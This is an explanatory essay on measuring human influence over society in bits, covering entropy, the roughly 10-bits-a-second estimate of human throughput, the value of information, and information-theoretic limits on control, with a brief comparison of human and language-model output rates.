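# Bits and Influence: How to Count What People Contribute to Steering Society

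## Counting human input in bits

People steer institutions and machines by sending signals. A voter marks a ballot, a president refuses to sign a bill, a central bank announces an inflation target, a shopper picks one brand over another, or a phone user skips one video and watches the next. Each signal settles an open question and so affects what a government, a market or a piece of software does next. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed how to measure how much any signal settles, using a unit called the bit. His theory founded the field of information theory.

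Ballots, clicks and radio transmissions can all be measured in bits. One way to measure influence is therefore to add up the bits people send and treat the total, here called the raw count, as the amount of steering they do. The complaint that a voter sends three bits every four years relies on this count, as does a recent attempt to quantify humanity's control over the world. But a central bank can redirect an economy by announcing a single number, while a million copies of one form letter may add almost nothing to the effect of the first. How serious this problem is depends on what exactly a bit measures.

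### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

A bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives you one bit. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough if each one halves the remaining candidates. Identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits.

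Real possibilities are rarely equally likely, and an expected result is worth less than a surprise. If an outcome had probability p, learning that it happened yields log₂(1/p) bits. Entropy is the average of that quantity over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If forecasters rightly give the favourite in an election a 95 per cent chance, a win for the favourite provides 0.07 bits of information and a loss provides 4.3 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.29 bits, less than a third of the entropy of a fair coin toss. Entropy depends on how things could have gone and on what the observer knew beforehand, so it can be low even though the ballot papers look the same as they would in a close race.

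Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a town clerk has no idea whether a resident wants a new road, and so has one bit of uncertainty. The resident ticks yes or no on a confusing form, and one resident in ten ticks the wrong box. After reading the form, the clerk is 90 per cent sure of the resident's wish. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the form has conveyed 0.53 bits. If the form were so confusing that people ticked at random, each tick would still have one bit of entropy, because the clerk could not predict it, but it would convey no information about what the resident wants.

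A channel, in Shannon's sense, is anything with an input and an output that depends on it, perhaps unreliably, such as a telephone line or the clerk's form. Its capacity is the most mutual information that can pass through it per use, over all ways of using it. The form with one error in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits per resident, but it conveys that much only when yes and no are equally common. In a town where 95 per cent of residents want the road, it conveys about 0.12 bits per resident, far below its capacity. Shannon proved that a sender who encodes a long message across many uses of a noisy channel can come as close to capacity as she likes with almost no errors, but she cannot exceed it with so few errors.

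Bits from independent signals add, so two fair coin tosses carry two bits. When signals depend on each other, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies. If a second letter is certain to repeat the first word for word, the two letters together have the same entropy as the first alone.

### What Shannon left out

Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of these definitions. A telephone line has to reproduce at one end whatever message a caller selects at the other, so engineers must design it to work for every message the caller might have chosen. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

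Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, separated three levels of communication problem in the essay that opens Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). The technical level concerns whether the symbols arrive accurately, the semantic level whether the receiver understands what the sender intended, and the effectiveness level whether the message makes the receiver do what the sender wanted. Shannon's mathematics applies in the first instance only to the technical level. Weaver points out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

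Steering belongs to the level of effectiveness, so measuring it in bits applies a unit from the technical level to a different problem. This is not necessarily a mistake. Weaver held that the engineering results might still bear on meaning, and a message that never arrives cannot change anyone's conduct, so a limit on what gets through may also be a limit on what people can bring about. People who use the raw count rely on this argument, so they need to know how many bits a person can send.

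### Ten bits a second

In the best-known estimate, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) of the California Institute of Technology put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. The two neuroscientists converted existing results into bits, drawing on a century of laboratory studies and on records from competitive games and memory sports (Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*).

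The leading example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that its entropy is only about 1 bit per character, an estimate that goes back to a 1951 paper by Shannon, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on that predictability, and their speed collapses when they have to copy random characters. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister described the result as roughly 1,000 different strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

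Measuring human input in bits requires deciding which differences in behaviour count. Striking a key in 91 milliseconds is physically different from striking it in 92, and an observer who records movements ever more finely will find ever more entropy, without limit. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by fixing a task. When the task is copying a manuscript, pressing different keys counts as different actions, while yawns, blinks and the force of each keystroke are noise. They subtract the entropy of the noise from the total entropy of the actions to get a mutual information.

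They apply the same method to tasks that need little movement, in case the fingers are what slows people down. The American speedcuber Tommy Cherry looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. They calculated these rates for other activities.

| Activity | Basis of the figure | Bits per second |
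|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Bits in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Typing English | Ten characters a second | 10 |
| Moving the arm between targets | Classic laboratory experiments | 10–12 |
| Following an English talk | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
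| Reading English | Characters read per second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | Information density times speech rate | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second exposures | 30–50 |

The range from 5 to 50 is wide for something presented as one number. Some of the high entries are generous. The speech figure includes much of the redundancy of language, as the researchers who measured it acknowledged. At least one entry outside this table seems too low. For the game Tetris, the paper gives about 7 bits a second, assuming 36 possible placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second. But 36 placements make 5.2 bits, so the rate would be between 16 and 21 bits a second. If this is an error, correcting it would not change the order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister call many of their numbers rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two, and say that information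 theory is no "magic bullet".

Older estimates are similar. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites several, including a 1980s figure of at most about 40 bits a second for conscious processing and a more recent one of 52 for cognition. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports a lower estimate of about two bits a second, which Landauer reached in 1986 by asking how fast people learn. People presumably retain less than they process, so the two kinds of estimate do not conflict.

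The main objection is that the tasks leave out the unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a stumble would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, have since made the case in a published comment. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, they argue that the limit holds for deliberate cognition, while the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Meister replies, in his interview with Neith, that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he knows of no demonstrated case. There is little dispute about conscious tasks. Sauerbrei called that part of the argument "pretty airtight", and Anthony Zador of Cold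 Spring Harbor Laboratory, who is thanked in the paper, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit.

For the question of steering, the conscious figure is the relevant one, because the signals that keep a person upright never reach a parliament or a shop. Tone of voice and emotion do travel alongside deliberate words, and a listener or a microphone can pick them up, but a person who reveals something this way has not thereby made a choice. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a discussion of brain implants, Jiang (2026) argues that a device may detect a word someone is considering, or an emotion they have not reported, but that the word or emotion becomes communication only when that person selects, confirms and authorises it.

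The rate may also not be constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, noted that the evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices between discrete options, so they studied people following a moving target instead. They divided the information shared between what people saw and what they did into a part that prediction could supply and a part that corrected errors. The error-correcting part, their proxy for the brain's processing rate, rose with the difficulty of the task. People apparently process as much information as the task demands. Zheng and Meister similarly think that life requires the full 10 bits a second only in worst-case situations and that the world usually changes much more slowly. The figure is best read as the rate people can reach when a task is demanding.

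The bit count also leaves out most of what makes a short message effective. Jiang observes that a skilled cuber makes a few high-level decisions a second, such as which face to turn next, while trained fingers, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube carry out the moves, which the count excludes. Speakers also share a vocabulary, a history and a situation, so a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that nobody had to transmit. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words ("Siri: sip beer") and leave the movements to the machine.

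Finally, almost all of these tasks have a correct answer that someone else has fixed. The copy typist's 10 bits a second come from the manuscript and the memory champion's digits come from the organisers, so neither person decides any of the content. The measurements show how fast information can pass through a person. That is a reasonable upper limit on how fast people could express choices of their own, but it is not an estimate of how fast they actually do.

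### Four hundred gigabits a second

In February 2025 an online essayist extended the figure from one person to the whole species. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. To steer the world is to narrow the set of ways it could turn out, towards those one prefers.
2. A choice between two options can at best halve that set, by discarding the worse half. However intelligent the chooser, n such choices narrow it by a factor of 2ⁿ at most, which is n bits of steering.
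3. Nobody makes choices at more than about 50 bits a second, the top of the measured range.
4. The choices of many people, taken together, carry at most the sum of what each carries alone.
5. There are about 8 billion people.

It follows that humanity's control over the world cannot exceed 50 times 8 billion, or 400 billion bits a second: 400 gigabits.

The total is a deliberately loose upper bound. As the essayist understood, reaching it would require all 8 billion people to choose independently of one another and yet act as a single rational agent with a single aim. At 10 bits a second per person, the bound falls to 80 gigabits a second, and people steer little while asleep, which lowers it further. This looseness doesn't harm the argument, which needs only an upper bound. Step 4 is a theorem about entropy, and the evidence described above supports step 3. The argument depends most on step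 2, which turns a limit on what people send into a limit on what they bring about. The essayist has had second thoughts about this step since a critic imagined someone who presses the "go" button on a machine that then acts on that person's behalf.

Even if every step of the calculation holds, the result is hard to interpret. One reader of the essay asked whether 400 gigabits was a little or a lot. It amounts to choosing, every second, one possibility out of a number that would take about 120 billion digits to write down. A number of bits can only be judged large or small by comparing it with another number of bits, and the calculation doesn't connect this one to anything people might want to control, such as a budget, an epidemic or a war.

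A companion essay compares the human total, rounded up to 500 gigabits a second, with the combined output of the leading language models, which was then around 10 million tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is roughly 100 megabits a second, one five-thousandth of the human figure. The conversion assumes about 10 bits per token, which is high if English carries 1 bit per character and a token is around four characters long. The token figure came from an AI research tool, and the essay warns that nobody had checked it carefully. It adds that both figures are upper bounds and that there is not much reason to compare them directly. The stated hope is that numbers like these might one day improve estimates of what people and machines can bring about, perhaps through empowerment, a machine learning measure based on channel capacity.

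The caution is sensible, because the comparison gives an odd result if taken literally. Suppose the output of language models grows ten-thousandfold while each model does exactly what its user asked. Machines would then emit more bits than people do, and by the raw count the human share of influence would have collapsed, even though nobody had lost any influence.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

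The definitions above suggest a way to take the raw count apart. Four separate questions apply to any signal that a person sends.

1. How much could it have varied? Entropy answers this, and in the simplest form of the raw count it is the only question that anyone asks.
2. Does it depend on what the sender wants? The mutual information between a person's wishes and the signal is its preference content. For the clerk's form it was 0.53 bits, and for the form that people ticked at random it was zero.
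3. Does the outcome depend on it? A pedestrian may press a crossing button with complete sincerity, but if nobody has wired the button to the lights, the traffic will stop when it would have stopped anyway.
4. How much is at stake? Two signals can each decide between two outcomes, and in one case the outcomes may be two shades of paint while in the other they are war and peace. Both signals carry one bit if the odds are even.

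A human input can score high on one measure, such as bit rate, without scoring high on others, such as how much it reflects the person's preferences or affects what happens. A copy typist sends 10 bits a second for hours, but the text carries no information about the typist's preferences. A train passenger who can pull an emergency cord sends almost no information. If someone pulls the cord on one journey in 10,000, its entropy is about 0.0015 bits a journey. But a pull reflects what the passenger wants, it stops the train, and someone's life may depend on it.

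## How much a bit is worth

Decision theory measures the worth of a signal by comparing the best a person can do with it and the best she can do without it. In the same way, a passenger's pull on the emergency cord matters because of what the train would otherwise have done. Ronald Howard of Stanford University published the method in 1966 as information value theory. *The Value of Information in War* describes it as valuing a reduction in uncertainty by the economic gain expected from better decisions.

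Suppose a person must choose an action a, her payoff u(a, ω) depends on an unknown state of the world ω, and a signal s may arrive before she chooses. The value of information is

V = E[max_a E(u(a, ω) | s)] − max_a E[u(a, ω)]

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. The quantity before the minus sign is the best expected result when the choice can depend on the signal. The quantity after it is the best expected result when she has to choose in ignorance.

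On a day with a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, a perfect forecast carries 0.47 bits, but how much it is worth depends on the price of an umbrella. Someone wearing a $500 suit that the rain would ruin loses $50 on average by going without one. If an umbrella costs $20, the sensible choice without a forecast is to buy it. With a perfect forecast, the person buys only on the one day in ten when it rains, so the average cost drops to $2 and the forecast is worth $18. The same forecast is worth $45 if umbrellas cost $50, and nothing if they cost $500, because saving the suit then costs as much as losing it.

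Suppose two messages answer yes-or-no questions, one minor and one major. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so each message carries one bit. Acting on the right answer is worth 1 for the minor question and 1,000 for the major one, and acting on a wrong answer is worth nothing. A person who guesses is right half the time, so she can expect 0.5 from the minor question and 500 from the major one. With the messages she gets 1 and 1,000, so the messages are worth the difference, 0.5 and 500.

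An article on cur.at retells an example of Howard's own, in which a firm bids for a contract and an imaginary clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. Suppose the firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid, independently, anywhere from 0 to $2 million. Without help, the firm does best to bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add about $10,000 to that, while learning the rival bid would add $281,000, even though the cost carries about 10 bits and the rival bid about 11, both measured to the nearest thousand dollars. The dollar values also don't add up as bits do. Learning both numbers adds $302,000, more than the sum of the two gains, because a firm that knows both can avoid every contract that would lose money.

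A signal can never be worth less than zero to someone who interprets it correctly, since she could always ignore it. But it can harm someone who interprets it badly, as an example in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) shows. A driver wants to change lanes, and a truck beside her may hide another car that is about to cut in. The truck brakes one time in ten, and when it does, the hidden car is cutting in six times out of ten. A driver who never notices the truck stays in her lane and is safe. A driver who sees it brake, but still assumes that hidden cars cut in only 15 per cent of the time, changes lanes. Seeing the truck gives her 0.47 bits, but on average she does worse than if she hadn't seen it.

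### Signals that are better for every decision

Howard's measure applies to one decision at a time. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell had already proved a result that covers every decision, whatever the stakes and whatever the person believed beforehand. Signal A is always at least as good as signal B if and only if someone who had only A could produce B by adding noise to it.

Suppose one resident in ten ticks the wrong box on the clerk's form, and a copyist then miscopies one tick in eight. The copy is wrong one time in five, and nobody who could read the original would do better with the copy, because she could add the noise herself and then act exactly as a holder of the copy would. This is the easy half of the theorem. The harder half is the converse, that if no added noise turns source A into source B, then B is worth more for some decision.

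Most pairs of signals fail Blackwell's condition because they are about different things. Adding noise cannot turn a resident's answer about a road into an answer about a library, or the reverse. A council choosing whether to build one of them can use only the answer about that project.

Two signals about the same question can carry the same number of bits and still differ in value. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an engineer can run one of two tests. An over-warning test flags every unsound bridge and half of the sound ones. An under-warning test flags half of the unsound bridges and none of the sound ones. Each test carries 0.31 bits about whether the bridge is sound.

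If leaving an unsound bridge open costs $4 million and closing a sound one costs $1 million, the engineer should close any bridge with more than a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. Without a test she closes this one, at an expected cost of $500,000. The over-warning test saves her $250,000 on average, because any bridge it passes is certainly sound and can stay open. The under-warning test saves her nothing, because a bridge it doesn't flag still has a one-in-three chance of being unsound and she would close it too.

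If the two costs are swapped, the ranking of the tests reverses. The engineer now closes a bridge only if the chance that it is unsound exceeds 80 per cent. A flag from the over-warning test raises that chance only to two in three, while a flag from the under-warning test raises it to certainty. A test that carries more bits is not always worth more. An improved under-warning test that caught 60 per cent of unsound bridges would carry 0.40 bits, but it would be worth nothing to an engineer who closes a bridge when the chance that it is unsound exceeds 20 per cent.

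Blackwell compared signals by their value across all decisions, while *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) compares decisions by how valuable they make every signal. One decision makes every signal at least as valuable as another decision does if and only if it is equivalent to that other decision plus a separate one, with the payoffs summed. For example, if stakes of 1 and 1,000 depend on the same question, the larger stake is equivalent to the smaller one plus a separate stake of 999. Giving people more options does not reliably make information more valuable. For example, an engineer who could prop up any bridge for very little money would do it every time and have no use for either test.

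### The decision that fits entropy

Since the worth of information depends on the decision, one can ask whether there is a decision for which that worth equals the number of bits. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, the economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019) answer a more general version of this question. They define the cost of uncertainty as how much a person expects to lose by not knowing the state of the world, and they call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals that cost in some decision problem. A measure is valid exactly when it is zero for someone who is certain and concave in the person's beliefs, which means that news never raises it on average.

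Entropy meets both conditions, but so do infinitely many other measures, each of which corresponds to a kind of decision. Variance, for example, is the expected loss from uncertainty for a person who has to estimate a number and loses the square of her error. The bridge engineer's expected loss from not knowing whether the bridge is sound rises linearly with the chance that it is unsound, peaks at $800,000 when that chance is 20 per cent, and then falls linearly to zero. At 50 per cent, where entropy is highest, her expected loss is only $500,000.

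Some natural-looking measures of news do not match its value in any decision. Frankel and Kamenica prove this for the distance that news moves a belief. By that measure, news that takes someone from 50 per cent to certainty counts as 0.5. If the same news comes in two instalments, and the belief moves first to 25 or 75 per cent and then to certainty, the expected total is 0.625. They also prove that a buyer who paid by distance would give the seller a reason to release the news in pieces. Bits give the same expected total however one divides the news.

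Entropy is the right measure of what information is worth when the decision is what odds to report. A forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome, and once the outcome is known she receives the logarithm of the probability she gave it. She scores zero if she was certain and right, and below zero otherwise. Her expected score is highest if she reports her real beliefs, in which case it is Σ p log₂ p, or minus the entropy. Since she would score zero if she knew the outcome in advance, not knowing it lowers her expected score by exactly the entropy. A signal raises her expected score, on average, by exactly its mutual information with the outcome. Xu reaches the same quantities by starting with general definitions of the worth of observing and predicting and then applying a logarithmic penalty.

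Frankel and Kamenica credit the link between entropy and a decision to John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, who published it in 1956 in a paper about gambling. Picture a long series of races between two evenly matched horses at even money, and a tipster who is right nine times in ten. For each race the gambler bets her whole fortune, nine-tenths of it on the horse that the tipster names and one-tenth on its rival. A correct tip multiplies her fortune by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. Her long-run rate of growth, counted in doublings per race, is

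0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53

Without the tips, the gambler can at best break even. Each tip carries 0.53 bits, like the clerk's form with its one error in ten, so the tips raise her growth rate by exactly the mutual information between them and the results. Kelly showed that this holds for any number of horses and at any odds, as long as she always bets all her money.

His result is the strongest possible support for the raw count, since it gives a real decision in which bits and gains match one for one. However, those gains are in the growth rate of the gambler's money. The same tip gives a gambler with $10 and a gambler with $10 million the same number of doublings but very different amounts of money. The match also depends on reinvesting the winnings. If the bookmaker accepts no more than $1 a race, a tipster who is right nine times in ten is worth 80 cents a race, and one who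 is right three times in four is worth 50 cents. The better tipster supplies 2.8 times as many bits but only 1.6 times as much money.

### A ceiling once the stakes are fixed

Even in decisions where bits don't measure a signal's worth, they can still put an upper limit on it. Suppose every payoff is between 0 and M, and let I be the mutual information between the signal and the state, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The signal is then worth at most M√(I/2).

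1. Let a(s) be the best action after signal s. A person without the signal could take that action anyway, so the best she can do in ignorance is at least the expected payoff of a(s) under her original beliefs.
2. The value of the signal is therefore at most the average, over all signals, of how much higher the expected payoff of a(s) is under her new beliefs than under her old ones.
3. Because payoffs lie between 0 and M, a change of beliefs can shift an expected payoff by at most M times the largest change in the probability of any event.
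4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps that largest change at √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, a measure in nats of how far s has shifted them.
5. The average of D over all signals is I, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The value is therefore at most M√(I/2).

For the yes-or-no question with 1,000 at stake, the ceiling compares with the actual value of a signal as follows.

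| How often the signal is right | Bits | Value | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 0.007 | 50 | 50 |
| 68 per cent | 0.1 | 184 | 186 |
| 89 per cent | 0.5 | 390 | 416 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | 500 | 589 |

The ceiling on a signal's value is almost exact for faint signals on an evenly balanced question. Because the ceiling rises with the square root of the information, faint signals can be worth far more than their share of bits. A signal that is right 55 per cent of the time has less than a hundredth of the bits of a perfect answer but a tenth of its value. For rare events the ceiling is far too high. If an emergency cord is pulled once in 10,000 journeys and each pull averts a loss of $10 million, the cord is worth $1,000 a journey, but its 0.0015 bits give a ceiling of about $226,000.

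For the minor question, with only 1 at stake, every value and ceiling in the table is a thousand times smaller, but the bits are the same. Bits therefore limit worth only once the stakes are fixed. Even then, the limit stops mattering at 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, where the ceiling reaches M, which no signal could exceed anyway. A person can send that much in under a third of a second at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated. Bits also set no minimum, since a signal of any length can be worth nothing.

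The values in the table are the best that any signal with that many bits could achieve on this question. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) reviews a general theory of such best values, which the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich and his colleague Grishanin developed in the mid-1960s. They looked for the highest expected payoff possible under a limit on the mutual information between the state and the action. Each further bit adds no more to this payoff than the one before. Belavkin remarks that units of information "have no monetary value" and that they set bounds on expected payoff only within a decision.

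### Well-chosen and badly chosen signals

A curve of best values assumes that someone has picked the ideal signal for each quantity of information. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that a little information may be worth nothing. The engineer who closes any bridge with more than a 20 per cent chance of being unsound will still close it if a report lowers the chance from 50 per cent to 45. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, showed that whether a little information is worthless depends on how one chooses the signal.

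Suppose the engineer can get 0.01 bits of information. A spot check that clears one in fifty sound bridges with certainty, and otherwise reveals almost nothing, carries about that much. It clears one bridge in a hundred overall and saves $1 million each time, so it is worth $10,000. A gauge that is right 56 per cent of the time also carries about 0.01 bits, but it is worth nothing, because she closes the bridge whatever the gauge reads. The gauge is worth something only when it is right more than 80 per cent of the time, which takes at least 0.28 bits. The under-warning test takes even more information, about 0.55 bits, because it is worthless until it catches more than three-quarters of unsound bridges.

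Whitmeyer proves that the pattern is general. He measures the amount of information by how far beliefs move on average, using measures such as the fall in entropy. If one picks the most useful signal for the decision at each amount, even a tiny amount of information has positive value, and the value rises with diminishing returns. With the least useful signal, the value stays at zero up to some threshold for almost any starting belief. The exceptions are beliefs that leave the person indifferent between two options.

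The result about the worst signal holds when people choose from a limited list of options, as voters and juries do. Someone who can adjust a dial by any amount will usually gain a little from a faint signal. With a limited list, whoever writes the question decides much of what the answers will be worth. Two questionnaires could collect the same number of bits from the same people and differ in value as much as the spot check and the gauge.

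### Entropy when the decision is unknown

A defender of entropy could accept all this and reply that people most need a measure of information when, like Shannon's telephone engineers, they don't know which decision the information will be used for. Entropy can be calculated without specifying actions or payoffs, it adds up across independent signals, and it gives, to within one question, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the state. It can also be defended without reference to action. Roche and Shogenji's *Information and Inaccuracy* interprets mutual information as the amount by which a signal can be expected to reduce the inaccuracy of a person's beliefs.

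Measuring inaccuracy, though, requires a scoring rule. The logarithmic rule leads to mutual information, but forecasters use the Brier score at least as often, and it leads to a different measure because it squares the errors in the stated probabilities. Frankel and Kamenica also worked out what entropy assumes about the unknown decision. When there are only two possible states, every decision is equivalent to a collection of yes-or-no choices, each with a cutoff like the engineer's 20 per cent. If we don't know the decision, we therefore don't know how much weight to give each cutoff.

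If every cutoff has equal weight, the measure of uncertainty is proportional to the variance, q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one of the two states. Entropy gives a cutoff r the weight 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 for a cutoff of 50 per cent, 101 for 1 per cent and 1,001 for 0.1 per cent. These weights add up to infinity, so they do not correspond to any probability distribution over decisions. For a related reason, entropy cannot be the expected loss from uncertainty in any decision with only finite payoffs. The forecaster with the logarithmic score loses an infinite amount if she rules out something that then happens.

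Changing how much each cutoff counts can reverse the ranking of two tests. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the bridge is sound, carries 0.28 bits, and the over-warning test carries 0.31. But when every cutoff counts equally and the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to 1, the 80 per cent test is worth more on average, at 0.045 compared with 0.042.

Giving every cutoff equal weight is also an assumption, and entropy's weights have a reasonable interpretation. The engineer's cutoff depends on the ratio between the harms of her two possible mistakes. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range of that ratio, so that ratios from 1 to 10 count as much as ratios from 10 to 100, produces exactly entropy's weights. This might suit a world in which one mistake is often a thousand times worse than the other. But it is still an assumption about stakes, and anyone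 who uses entropy as a neutral measure is making it.

The case for using entropy to measure the value of information is stronger for some kinds of decision. Economists have proved that, for investors with given starting beliefs, ranking signals by how much investors would pay for them gives the same order as ranking them by how much they reduce entropy, whatever the investors' wealth or tastes. No similar ranking holds across all starting beliefs.

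Bits are also a natural unit for the cost of a signal. Frankel and Kamenica distinguish measures of the benefits of information from measures of the cost of acquiring or processing it, and note that economists who study limited attention often base that cost on the expected fall in entropy. Zheng and Meister's rate measures the time a signal takes, and at that rate the answer worth 0.5 and the answer worth 500 each take a tenth of a second to send.

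## How much a bit can steer

Bits are better justified as a measure of control than as a measure of worth. Several theorems relate the number of bits a controller receives or sends to what it can do.

An early result is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, published in 1956. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather and the gardener can set the vents to either of two positions. In any one position, each kind of weather produces a different temperature. Each temperature can then arise from at most two kinds of weather, one for each vent position, so however she matches the vents to the weather, she can't get fewer than four temperatures. If the eight kinds of weather are equally likely, they have 3 bits of entropy. Her two vent positions can cancel at most 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits in the temperature. To hold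 one temperature in all weather, she needs at least eight positions.

### Looking before acting

The gardener can see the weather before she adjusts the vents. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much such observation can add to control. They judged a controller by how far it lowers a system's entropy, so a perfectly controlled system ends in a known state wherever it began. They regarded low entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

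Their limit applies to a single action:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that an observing controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that a controller could remove without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's choice of action C. Each bit a controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best non-observing controller removes.

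Suppose a lamp in a distant room is equally likely to be on or off, and a button reverses it. Someone who can't see the lamp removes no uncertainty about its final state, because it is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not she presses the button. If she can see the lamp, that one bit of observation lets her remove one bit of uncertainty, because she can press the button only when the lamp is on and so ensure that it ends up off.

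A timer that cuts the power at midnight also removes that bit, without observing anything. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare such blind actions to a throttle or a hand brake. Blind actions can remove a lot of uncertainty with very little communication. For example, a dispatcher who doesn't know which of 20 trains are moving removes up to 20 bits with one message ordering them all to stop.

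The proof in their fuller paper uses the idea that a controller that observes is a collection of blind controllers, each working on a system about which something is already known.

1. Sort all the cases by the action c that the controller took. Within one group the action is fixed, so the controller behaves exactly like a blind one. The only difference is that the system's state now follows the narrower distribution of states that lead to c.
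2. No blind action removes more than ΔH_open from any starting distribution. Within each group, the final entropy is therefore at least the entropy of the initial state given c, less ΔH_open.
3. Averaged over the groups, the final entropy is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so the overall final entropy is at least as large.
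5. The entropy removed is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, which equals I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

Controllers don't always remove as many bits of entropy as they learn. If the person with the button has a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, she learns 0.53 bits and removes 0.53 bits, the most the limit allows. But suppose the lamp is on nine nights in ten. Its state then has 0.47 bits of entropy, and the same sensor tells her 0.21 bits. If she presses whenever the sensor shows the lamp on, the lamp ends up off nine nights in ten, so its entropy is still 0.47 bits. She would have done as well by pressing every night without looking. Entropy also doesn't reflect that a lamp that was usually on is now usually off, which may be the only thing she cares about.

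The limit is much less useful over many steps. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates it as a limit on a single action, and Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the multi-step version "very weak". That version adds up the bits that each action shares with the state just before it, and guarantees only that some strategy stays within the total. Other strategies may exceed it, because the total leaves out the links between earlier measurements and the present action.

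Repeated measurements also give overlapping information. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) tracks entropy through a series of control steps and counts only the information each measurement adds to the earlier ones. If the temperature in the greenhouse changes once an hour, a gardener who reads the thermometer every minute takes 60 readings an hour but learns little more than she would from one.

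### A password worth a million bits

People who study the theory of agents have asked online how many more bits of optimisation someone can apply to the world after observing one more bit of it. The question sounds like the one Touchette and Lloyd had answered. Participants in the discussion measured optimisation in much the same way as empowerment, through channel capacity. Someone receives a random goal and acts on it, and an onlooker who sees only the outcome tries to infer the goal. The bits of optimisation are the most mutual information that any way of acting can create between the goal and the outcome. The conjecture was that observing n bits adds at most n bits of optimisation.

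The lamp fits the conjecture. Its final state is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, its initial state and the decision to press, so it ends up on if it was on and she didn't press, or if it was off and she did. Someone who can't see the lamp has no influence over its final state, because pressing and not pressing each leave it on or off with equal chances. An onlooker would learn nothing about her goal, so she has 0 bits of optimisation. Once she can see the lamp, she can choose whether it ends up on or off, which is 1 bit.

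A password provides a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a computer stores a million random bits and lets a user overwrite them with her own message only if she types a randomly chosen 50-bit password. Without seeing the password, she has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, or about one in a million billion. Her capacity is therefore about a million bits times that chance, or roughly a billionth of a bit. With the password, it is a million bits. The 50 observed bits have added about 20,000 bits each, and since the store could be any size, there is no fixed limit on how much capacity one observed bit can add. No fixed multiplier works either, because capacity in the lamp example goes from 0 bits to 1.

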